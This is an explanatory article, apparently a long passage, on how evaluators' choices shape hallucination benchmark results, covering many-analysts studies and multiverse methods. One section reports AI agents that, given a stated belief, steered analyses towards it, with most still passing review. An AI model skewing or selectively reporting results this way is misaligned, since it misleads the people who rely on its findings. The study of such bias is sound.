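# How much the results of hallucination benchmarks depend on the evaluator's choices

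## What a hallucination benchmark measures and where choices enter

A hallucination benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model hallucinates, meaning that it presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source text does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text after training on very large collections of writing. Their prose is fluent whether or not the content is right. A model may, for example, name the wrong scorer of a goal, describe a bookshop that does not exist, or add to a summary a figure that the original document lacks.

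Developers, customers and journalists use hallucination benchmarks mostly to compare models, usually in claims like "model A hallucinates less than model B". The percentages behind such a claim depend both on the models and on decisions by whoever ran the test, such as how to word the instructions and how to treat "I don't know". Another competent evaluator could have made many of these decisions differently. Social scientists call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". To find out how much it matters, they rerun the analysis under all the defensible combinations of choices and look at the spread of results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) sets out this method for use across disciplines. Applying it to a hallucination benchmark first requires identifying the choices involved.

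### Two kinds of test

In a factual recall test, the model answers questions without documents, and the evaluator checks its answers against known facts. One question in the SimpleQA benchmark is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, which the model can only get from its training.

In a faithfulness test, the model receives a document, and the evaluator checks whether the document supports what the model writes. The software company Vectara runs a public ranking of this kind, in which models summarise documents. One document, from the technical manual of an electronic device, states that certain reserved pins should be pulled down. A summary that said to pull them up would contain a hallucination, which a checker could identify from the document alone.

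The same answer can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the source.

Six benchmarks matter most for these comparisons. The oldest, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), is a recall test of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens if you smash a mirror. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder set, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, of 6,000 questions on 42 topics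 in law, health, software and other fields. HalluLens (Bang and colleagues) generates fresh questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, adds questions about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, and includes some existing faithfulness tests.

On the faithfulness side, Vectara's leaderboard has models summarize articles from a pool of over 7,700 and ranks them by how many of their summaries an automatic classifier flags as hallucinated. FaithBench contains summaries by ten models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Its makers chose 75 difficult articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

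### One question from start to finish

The Weghorst question goes through seven steps before it affects the comparison of two models, and the evaluator makes a choice at each step.

The first choice is whether to include the question in the test. SimpleQA's human trainers had to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and a question stayed in only if a second trainer independently reached the same answer. This is why the question includes the term "open-play", which excludes the penalties from the shoot-out that followed the match. The trainers also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Jackson and colleagues instead screened their questions against models from many companies. Filtering on one company's errors may leave questions that are harder for that company's models than for its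 rivals', so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models as a check.

The evaluator next chooses the prompt, which can be the question alone or can include instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to give just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. For a side experiment on confidence, Wei and colleagues asked for the model's "best guess". A model that is unsure who scored against Argentina might well decline under the first instruction and name somebody under the second. Most differences between prompts are more mundane. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four public software libraries use four different prompt templates for the same multiple-choice science test.

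The model then produces an answer, which may differ each time it is asked the same question. It builds text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely candidates. Lin and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely one. The default temperatures in Epoch AI's four libraries range from 0 to 1. The evaluator also decides how many times to ask each question. Jackson and colleagues go through their full question set once, while Bang and colleagues average three rounds on their short questions. If anyone can download the model, the evaluator also chooses which company's servers to use, and some cut off long answers earlier than others.

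Suppose the model answers that it does not know who scored, but that it could have been Virgil van Dijk. A judge, which may be a person, a language model or a trained classifier, then labels the answer according to instructions. Wei and colleagues use a version of ChatGPT as the judge and instruct it to label an answer "incorrect" if it contradicts the correct one, even if the model hedges, so van Dijk counts as a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues give their judge a nearly identical example, in which a model says it does not know who devised a thought experiment and then offers two names, and they label it "not attempted". The same kind of answer therefore counts as a hallucination on one benchmark and as an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or says it does not know, on the other.

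Evaluators must also decide how to grade near misses. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues have a separate label, "partially correct", for an answer of "25". SimpleQA has no such label, and its instructions require numbers to be right to the last significant figure, so "25" would probably be marked wrong. Evaluators also choose who or what does the grading. Lin and colleagues labelled answers by hand and also trained a language model to imitate their labels, while Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human graders and chose one from Google. Vectara's classifier scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as hallucinated, though another evaluator could have set the threshold slightly higher or lower.

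A scoring rule turns the labels into numbers. "Wout Weghorst" should clearly earn credit, but evaluators can count "I don't know" as a failure, a success or neutral, or leave the question out of the calculation. TruthfulQA counts it as a success. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore score informativeness separately. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

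The evaluator then averages over the questions, usually weighting each equally, so topics with more questions count for more. SimpleQA has 858 questions on science and technology and 550 on art, so knowing art well raises a model's score less than knowing science and technology equally well. Averaging within each topic first and then across topics would give the topics equal weight. Bang and colleagues balance difficulty instead, drawing equal numbers of Wikipedia pages from ten levels of difficulty for their short questions. The evaluator also has to decide how to handle requests that fail for technical reasons. In an experiment on the companies that host models, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. For its public results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score.

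Last, the evaluator compares two averages. Many models come in several settings, so the evaluator may have to choose which setting of "model B" to use. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists GPT-5 with "high" and with "minimal" reasoning as separate entries. The evaluator also decides which models are eligible. For its list of the 25 best, Vectara admitted only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles, and a cut-off of 90% could have let in others. The evaluator must also decide how large a gap between averages counts as a difference.

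A configuration is one complete set of evaluation choices (prompt, sampling settings, judge and scoring rule). Even two reasonable options for each of the four give sixteen configurations. Each configuration yields a verdict on A and B, but a published comparison normally reports only one.

### Arbitrary choices and choices that change the question

These alternatives should not all be treated alike. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) raised this objection to colleagues who had begun rerunning their analyses in hundreds of ways, often with little argument that the options were interchangeable. They call a choice arbitrary only if there are good reasons, apart from the results, to expect the alternatives to measure the same thing about equally well and with about the same precision.

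The wording of an instruction is the clearest example of an arbitrary choice in a benchmark. "Answer the question below briefly" and "Give a short answer to the following question" serve the same purpose, and nobody wants to know which model hallucinates less under just one of them. If model A does better with one wording and model B with the other, the test has not shown which model hallucinates less. The evaluator can fix this by averaging over many wordings or withdrawing the verdict.

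Deciding whether "I don't know" counts as a failure is a different sort of choice, because it changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose two imaginary models are each asked 100 questions. Model A answers 30 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 50, while model B answers 60 correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. If only false answers are failures, A does better, with 20 failures against 30. If abstentions count too, B does better, with 40 against 70. This reversal doesn't mean the results are unstable, since each ranking is correct under its own definition of failure. Somebody who will look up whatever the model leaves unanswered has reason to prefer A, and somebody who needs an answer immediately may prefer B. More testing would not reconcile the two rankings, and averaging the failure counts would produce a number that suits neither user.

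Some alternatives address the same question less accurately or less precisely, such as a judge that often mislabels answers or a sample of 100 SimpleQA questions instead of all 4,326. Del Giudice and Gangestad would exclude such options from the comparison when better ones are known, because a ranking that flips under a bad judge is mostly evidence about the judge.

Choices can be widely used without being interchangeable. Short and colleagues distinguish "defensible" options, each of which could pass peer review by itself, from "equivalent" ones. In their example, researchers score a psychological task either by the proportion of correct responses or by a measure of sensitivity that corrects for a person's bias towards one response. Both scores are defensible and widely used, but they are not equivalent because they measure different things.

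The line is open to dispute in several places that matter for hallucination. The sentence about admitting ignorance in the AA-Omniscience prompt can be read as a fair warning that changes only how the instructions are worded. It can also be read as changing what is measured, from how a model behaves by default to how well it holds back when told to. The hedged guess about van Dijk is open to dispute too. People who worry about readers coming away with a false belief will call it a wrong answer, while others will credit the model for admitting uncertainty. FaithBench's annotators had two grey-area labels, "questionable" and "benign", for passages that did not fit a plain yes or no. Even the definition of hallucination is contested. Bang and colleagues imagine a model with training data up to September 2023 which answers, after the Paris Games, that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo.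 They call this a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. Most recall tests apply a broader definition in practice, under which it is a hallucination.

Del Giudice and Gangestad put choices of this uncertain sort in a separate category and recommend analysing the alternatives separately, as exploration, without pooling them. Short and colleagues add that equivalence always depends on a criterion chosen at the researcher's discretion. Two evaluators can therefore classify the same alternatives differently without either being wrong. But an evaluator who has already seen the rankings can dismiss any unwelcome one as the answer to a different question, so Short and colleagues advise researchers to record their classification, with reasons, before they run the analysis.

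### What it means for a claim to survive

The claim "Model A hallucinates less than model B" is too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of questions, the conditions, and how hallucinations are counted to compare the two models' rates. Such a specific claim survives reanalysis if the order of the two models stays the same when an evaluator varies the arbitrary choices and holds the rest fixed, and if the gap is larger than repeated runs of an identical setup would produce by chance. The rates themselves may change. If a different judge raised A's rate from 5% to 12%, the claim would still hold as long as B's rate was higher than A's under both judges. Survival is a matter of degree, which can be expressed as the share of configurations that rank the models in the opposite order from the majority.

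When an evaluator's choice changes the question, the claim becomes several claims that need separate tests. For the two imaginary models above, "A gives fewer false answers" might be true under every paraphrase and every competent judge, while "A fails less often" might be false under all of them.

A claim can survive and still be wrong, because all the configurations may share a flaw. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. One is about the date of Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable sources disagree. Rewording the prompt or replacing the judge doesn't fix that question. A claim's failure to survive also doesn't establish the opposite claim. If the verdict flips between two equally good prompts, there is no more reason to rank B first than to rank A first.

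## What happened when many teams analysed the same data

To find out how much a result depends on who produced it, researchers can give many analysts the same data and question and have them work separately. Social scientists and neuroscientists have run several of these "many-analysts" studies, and in 2026 some researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents in place of people. The studies dealt with referees, brain scans, immigration and stock markets, and none gave a hallucination benchmark to several independent teams. But their analysts, much like a benchmark evaluator, had to make many small decisions before they had a number to publish.

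### Referees, brain scans and immigration

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams used the same career records of about 2,000 players in the top men's leagues of four European countries, with skin tone rated from photographs. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89, or 11% lower odds, to 2.93, or almost three times the odds. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant difference to the disadvantage of dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant difference.

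In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues did something similar with brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain feature of the task. No two teams chose the same sequence of steps. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of how researchers interpret such scans, lists the share of teams that answered yes for each hypothesis. It was 84% for one, about 6% for the least supported ones, and between 22% and 37% for most of the others, so on each of those at least one team in five contradicted the majority.

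The teams' analyses agreed more than these answers suggest. Some teams gave different answers even though their intermediate statistical maps, which show where brain activity changed, were very similar. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps from all the teams, they found considerable agreement about which regions were active. At least some of the disagreement therefore arose late in the analysis, when each team turned its map into a yes-or-no answer. Whether model A hallucinates less than model B is also a yes-or-no question, and a small change in the underlying scores can reverse the answer.

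The largest attempt to explain such a spread is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running survey of attitudes, and covered 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The organisers tried to remove any incentive to favour a particular result by making everyone who finished a co-author, whatever they found, and by having each team submit a plan before it ran its analysis.

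The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the claim predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the claim in 54 (61%), supported it in 23 (26%) and said in the other 12 that it could not be settled with the data.

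Breznau and colleagues then identified 166 decisions behind the models, such as how to measure support for a policy and which countries to include. The 107 decisions that at least three teams had made explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

All the differences between the teams' results must ultimately come from something the teams did, so that last number does not mean that 95% of the spread was random. But only 71 teams had numerical results, and they differed from each other in dozens of ways. A decision that raises the estimate in one analysis and lowers it in another will seem to have no effect unless the statistical analysis also includes combinations of decisions, and Breznau and colleagues had too few teams to include more than a handful of combinations at a time. They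 also simulated 2,304 models by combining 23 decisions in every way they considered possible. Even in those models, the decisions explained only about 16% of the variance.

Analysts sometimes agree more closely than this. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 independent analyses of brain activity data measured with light. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

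The studies are too different to give one figure for how much analysts disagree in general. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* looked for social-science projects whose results could be put on a common scale and found three, including the football project. It excluded the brain-scan project because those teams had reported only yes-or-no answers, and the immigration project because each team had reported several estimates for the same hypothesis.

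### How often published conclusions held up

Organisers of many-analysts projects may pick questions on which they expect people to disagree, so the early results could be worst cases. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) sought a more representative picture in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They started from a stratified random sample of studies published in journals between 2009 and 2018, took one claim from each of 100 studies, and gave each claim to at least five analysts, along with the original paper and data. 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. The project is the closest human counterpart to asking how often a published comparison of two models would hold if another evaluator had run the test.

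The analysts seldom reproduced the size of the effect. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and found that only 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original. This margin is narrow, since researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. With a margin of 0.20, 57% matched. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers.

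Analysts reproduced the original conclusions more often than the original estimates. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the original conclusion. In 24% the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts agreed with the original on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of them agreed on 80. If every reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five analysts would have agreed with the original on only about 22 claims. So the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims.

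In a comparison of two language models, the 2% would be cases where a second evaluator ranks them the other way round, and the 24% cases where the second evaluator cannot tell them apart. These rates probably don't carry over to such comparisons. Every original claim in the sample rested on a statistically significant result, and the organisers had excluded papers where an attempt to reproduce the original numbers with the original method had failed. A published claim about two models whose scores are one point apart has much weaker support. The reanalysts could also see the original method, which may have drawn some of them towards using it, though Aczel and colleagues note that others may have wanted to find something new.

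Inexperience does not seem to have caused the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as the rest. Claims based on large samples fared no better than claims based on small ones, but the type of study did matter. Analysts unanimously confirmed nearly half of the claims from experiments, but less than a third of those from observational data, where researchers record what happens without intervening.

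### Whether the teams answered the same question

*Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science by many-analyst studies* sets out the reasoning behind such studies: the more the results vary, the less credible any single result is. This reasoning holds only if the analysts were all trying to answer the same question. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the analysts in the football study were trying to answer different questions.

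Auspurg and Brüderl read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the question about red cards. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players were sent off. Most wanted to know about discrimination, which requires comparing players who are alike in other respects that affect red cards, such as whether they play in defence. Others looked for the set of variables that best predicted a red card and checked whether it included skin tone. A few deliberately tried unorthodox methods to add something different to the pool of results.

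To see how much this mattered, Auspurg and Brüderl settled on the question about discrimination and ran 486 models they considered reasonable for answering it. All the odds ratios were above 1, with a median of 1.28. Their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original 29 teams. Auspurg and Brüderl also found a standard deviation of only 0.10 among the ten original teams that had clearly studied discrimination. Ten teams is a small sample, but they had chosen their methods independently, whereas two people drawing up a list of models may overlook some and so get too narrow a range.

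So most of the spread in the estimates seems to have come from the vague question. But the yes-or-no verdicts did not become more uniform. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a statistically significant result, compared with 69% of teams in the original study. Auspurg and Brüderl also doubt that the consistent answer is correct. The data behind all 486 models leave out, for example, how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, and they think a few such omissions could account for the whole difference.

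The immigration study met similar criticism from the sociologist Per Engzell. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses and measurements carefully. They add that they meant to recreate an ordinary situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. On this view, the vagueness is part of what they were measuring, because readers of a normal paper face it too. This seems a fair defence of the study, but it implies that the spread of results should not be read as uncertainty about one well-defined quantity.

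Teams can reach different results even when their instructions are specific. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the effect of the same policy three times. In the first round they had few constraints, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. In the second round the organisers prescribed a research design, and the range grew slightly, to 4.0 points. It narrowed only in the third round, when the organisers also supplied cleaned data. Evidently, the teams' earlier estimates had depended on decisions they made while preparing the data, a stage that papers often describe only briefly.

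Readers should therefore treat differences between results as uncertainty only when the analysts were answering the same question. Two evaluators measuring hallucination can agree about every answer a model gives and still publish very different failure rates because they treat abstentions differently. If their rates still differed after they adopted the same definition of failure, the remaining gap would reflect the prompts, the judges or chance.

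### AI agents as the analysts

Many-analysts projects take a lot of work. A finance study with 164 teams, cited in Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), occupied 343 researchers for the equivalent of 27 years. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself over many steps, can do an analysis in minutes. Gao and Xiao therefore modelled an experiment on the finance study but used 150 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. Each agent received ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund, about 7 billion rows, and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

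The agents disagreed too, sometimes for a reason that was easy to identify. For trading volume, the middle half of their estimates of the yearly trend spanned 10.7 percentage points, almost entirely because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in numbers of shares. Among agents that made the same choice, this range was at most 0.25 points. This looks like the football problem again, since the dollar value of trading can grow while the number of shares traded does not. The disagreement on other hypotheses was harder to explain. For market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance, and the typical estimate changed sign depending on a technical detail of how the agent computed its measure.

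Gao and Xiao then had agents review each other's reports and revise their own, which hardly changed the spread. When they next showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, the spread shrank substantially, mainly because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement reached by imitation is not evidence that the shared method is right.

They also had agents reanalyse ten papers from a leading management journal. The agents listed the defensible alternative analyses for each paper, discarded those that failed a set of validity criteria, and ran the rest, a procedure known as multiverse analysis. Across the papers, the share of acceptable analyses that kept the direction of the main published result ranged from 22% to 100%. Statistical significance was less robust, and in two papers no acceptable analysis preserved both the direction and the significance. Five of the ten papers explicitly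 claimed that their results were robust, but their own data did not support the claim.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) examined whether an analyst's beliefs can influence the result without any intention to cheat, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They chose four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and social policy, for which they used the same survey as Breznau and colleagues. Each of 160 agents received a short paragraph stating a belief, for example for or against immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and selected one to report.

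On immigration, the average estimates from the two camps of agents differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The human comparison that Miao and colleagues use covers only the 42 teams with a stated position on immigration, and Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between teams' attitudes and their results. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the two camps of agents still differed by 0.008.

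Because the agents logged every step, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. In the first round the two groups got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they reacted to what they found, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. In one case two agents saw essentially the same weak negative relationship between immigration and support for social policy, and reacted in different ways that would both be normal for a competent researcher. The anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them.

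Reviewers who saw only a summary of the final analysis passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of the human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts did not agree very well with each other (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a pass means little more than that nothing was obviously wrong.

Miao and colleagues also used agents to map the range of possible answers to the immigration question. They kept 4,392 models that had passed review, of which 71% gave a negative estimate and nearly all the rest a positive one. A program trained on the choices behind each model could predict the sign of its estimate well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Breznau and colleagues could explain only 2.6% of the spread among human teams, but they were explaining the size of the estimates rather than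 the sign. Miao and colleagues also had thousands of fully logged analyses and a method that can learn from combinations of choices. More analyses and better records might therefore explain some of the remaining spread among human teams.

With such a map, Miao and colleagues can calculate an m-value, the probability that an analysis drawn from the map gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They found that 13.5% of the human estimates fell in the most extreme 5% of the map, and interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that the map is too narrow, which would make ordinary human results look extreme. Gao and Xiao found that their agents used a narrower set of methods than human teams do, and about a fifth of the human models on immigration used methods missing from the agents' map.

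All these attempts to explain a spread need a list of the choices behind it, which researchers usually draw up using categories they thought of in advance. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, argue that this misses too many choices. They cite an earlier experiment with AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the prepared categories, and one decision that the categories missed changed the conclusion. Their tool starts from the code of each analysis. A language model extracts every concrete decision, merges those that differ only in wording, and groups the alternatives that exclude each other, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

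The tool also compares the code with the written report and flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the text. Balaji and colleagues keep the viewer from showing how any single option would change the result, so that people can judge whether the option is acceptable without being influenced by its effect.

### What carries over to benchmarks

Benchmark evaluators also make choices that they may not notice and so may not report. Someone who runs a test through a public software library inherits its prompt template and temperature setting, and the four libraries that Epoch AI compared differ on these. If several evaluators get the same ranking with the same library, their agreement is weak evidence for the ranking. They may agree because they share a method, like Gao and Xiao's agents after they had seen the top-rated reports.

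The experiment with beliefs is relevant to companies that test their own models. Suppose a developer's new model scores worse than expected. The staff might look for a fault in the prompt or the judge, find a real one, fix it, and run the test again. They might not have looked if the model had scored better than expected. Even if each correction was justified, the published comparison would still favour the developer's own model.

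Explaining the spread should be much easier for benchmarks than for surveys. Breznau and colleagues could not go back to 1985 and interview people again, so they had to infer the effect of each decision from teams that differed in many ways at once. A benchmark evaluator can change only the judge and see how far the scores move, then change only the prompt, then change both. Running the same setup twice shows how much of the movement is chance. The main limits are that human graders are expensive and that nobody can repeat a test exactly after a company withdraws or updates the model.

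Scoring a benchmark is also simpler than estimating a causal effect. To find out whether immigration lowers support for pensions, a researcher has to separate its effect from everything else that differs between countries, and there are many ways to attempt this. Counting wrong answers requires no such adjustment, and a benchmark is closer to an experiment because the evaluator can put identical questions to both models. Claims from experiments held up better in the sample of Aczel and colleagues, so rankings of models can reasonably be expected to be more robust than the football or immigration results. But for more than half of the claims from experiments, at least one analyst failed to confirm the original conclusion.

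Because rerunning a benchmark is cheap, an evaluator can also try dozens of configurations and publish the one that most favours a particular model. Readers would probably not notice, because the final report omits the discarded runs and the chosen configuration may be perfectly defensible. Miao and colleagues' agents produced steered analyses for about $1.68 each, and most of them passed review.

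## How to rerun a comparison under every defensible choice

An evaluator can't publish a favourable configuration by itself if readers expect to see the others. A multiverse analysis reports the results of every configuration in a stated set of defensible ones, as Gao and Xiao's agents did for management papers. Psychologists developed the method in the 2010s, after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate. Specification curve analysis is a similar method that adds a standard plot of the results and a statistical test of the whole set. A "specification" is one complete set of analysis choices, like a configuration of a benchmark.

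### The procedure

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) demonstrates its method on a disputed claim about hurricanes. Jung, Shavitt and colleagues had reported in 2014 that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then printed four critical letters proposing other analyses in which the effect disappeared.

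The analyst first lists the decisions between the raw data and the result, with the reasonable options for each. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five major decisions in the hurricane study by Jung and colleagues: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which other variables to control for, what type of regression to run, and what form the effect should take. Jung and colleagues left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey. Another researcher might have kept both, dropped only Katrina, or also dropped the storms that did the most damage.

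The analyst also needs a rule for which options to include. Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification if it is consistent with the theory, they expect it to be statistically valid, and it does not duplicate another one in the set. For example, researchers who want the logarithm of a count that can be zero often add 1 to it first. Adding 1.1 would be just as valid, but it would be left out because it is practically the same analysis.

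The analyst then forms every combination of options and removes those that make no sense. Short and colleagues stress that this check has to cover whole combinations, because two options can each be reasonable and still clash. On a hallucination benchmark, for example, a prompt that forbids the model from saying "I don't know" clashes with a scoring rule that rewards abstentions. Short and colleagues also advise analysts to list the combinations they removed and explain why.

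For the hurricanes this left 1,728 specifications, and Simonsohn and colleagues ran all of them. When there are too many to run, they suggest a random sample of a few thousand. Some evidence suggests that a sample can be enough. For a multiverse analysis in *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern built 61,440 versions of a program that predicts who has public health insurance in the United States. A random 1% of these was enough to estimate the importance of the most influential decisions almost exactly, but it ranked the minor ones much less accurately.

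The analyst displays the results in a specification curve, which plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks below each one showing which options produced it. The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death for a feminine name to twelve more, and 1,704 of the 1,728 were positive. The marks showed that only unusual combinations of options produced negative estimates. But only 37 estimates were statistically significant. Even an analyst who kept the original set of storms and the original treatment of storm damage would have lost significance by changing almost any other arbitrary choice. So readers did not have to settle the dispute between the critics and the original authors over the damage variable.

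The last step is to test all the estimates jointly. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 have the same sign, but they all come from the same storms and would tend to agree even if names had no effect. To measure this tendency, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reran all the specifications each time. The signs agreed at least as closely as in the real data in about 16% of the shuffles, and 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets produced at least 37 significant results. The real curve therefore looked much like one produced by chance.

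They got a different result for a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which employers were less likely to call back job applicants with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications showed an effect in the same direction. This alone was weak evidence, because the same was true of about a quarter of the shuffled data sets. But 85 of the 90 estimates were also statistically significant, which almost never happened after shuffling.

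An evaluator could run a similar test by deciding at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' labels, "A" and "B". Each swap must apply to that question's results under all configurations. If the two models are equally good, the swaps make no systematic difference, so the swapped data show how often the configurations would agree merely because they share the same questions.

### A grid of eight configurations

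Suppose an evaluator compares two models by their wrong-answer share, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. The evaluator has two prompt wordings, two competent judges, and two rules for numerical answers, and considers the options for each choice interchangeable. The strict rule treats a rounded number as wrong, and the lenient rule accepts it. The three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

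| Prompt | Judge | Scoring rule | Model A wrong | Model B wrong | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | strict | 24% | 30% | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | lenient | 22% | 27% | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | strict | 32% | 34% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | lenient | 30% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | strict | 25% | 28% | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | lenient | 23% | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | strict | 33% | 32% | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | lenient | 31% | 29% | −2 |

The reversal share is the fraction of configurations won by the model that wins less often. If model A does better in six configurations and model B in two, the reversal share is min(6, 2)/8 = 0.25. A tie counts for neither model but stays in the denominator. The share is at most one half. SafetyRepro, a study of language-model evaluations, uses the same measure.

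If two evaluators each picked a different configuration at random, they would contradict each other with probability 12/28, or about 0.43, even though three quarters of the configurations favour A. The eight configurations form 28 pairs, and 6 × 2 = 12 of these contain one configuration that favours A and one that favours B. In general, if *a* of *n* configurations favour one model and *b* favour the other, the probability is 2*ab*/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

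Both reversals occur when the second prompt is used with the second judge. An evaluator who started from the first row and changed one choice at a time, as people often do to check a result, would have found A ahead every time and called the result robust.

To fill the grid, the evaluator has to run each model only twice, once per prompt, since a new judge or scoring rule can be applied to the same answers. Because the rows share these answers, they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. Short and colleagues warn that overlapping analyses can give a false impression of robustness, because they partly retest the same variation in the data.

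### Longer rankings

Most leaderboards rank more than two models. To compare two rankings of the same models, one can count the inversions, which are pairs of models that the rankings place in opposite order. For example, if one configuration ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, then two of the ten pairs are inverted, A with B and D with E.

Kendall's tau turns this count into a number from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), with unrelated rankings scoring around 0. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of inversions, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

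Two models can switch order even when tau is high. A list of 25 models contains 300 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 still leaves 15 pairs reversed, and one of them may be the top two models. Tau also gives every pair the same weight, whether the two models are nearly tied or far apart. Somebody choosing between two models should look at the reversal share for that pair, while tau is more useful for judging a whole leaderboard.

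### Which choices can change the order

A choice can change every score on a leaderboard without changing the ranking. The following numbers, again imaginary, show two models' shares of wrong answers under an original setup and after each of two changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 10% | 12% |
| Stricter judge | 30% | 32% |
| Reworded prompt | 12% | 11% |

The stricter judge adds 20 points to both rates, so A remains two points ahead. The reworded prompt adds two points to A's rate and takes one off B's, which puts B ahead. If you looked at either model alone, the choice of judge would seem much more important than the choice of prompt.

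To see why this holds in general, one can split each score into four parts:

score = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the choice + interaction between model and choice

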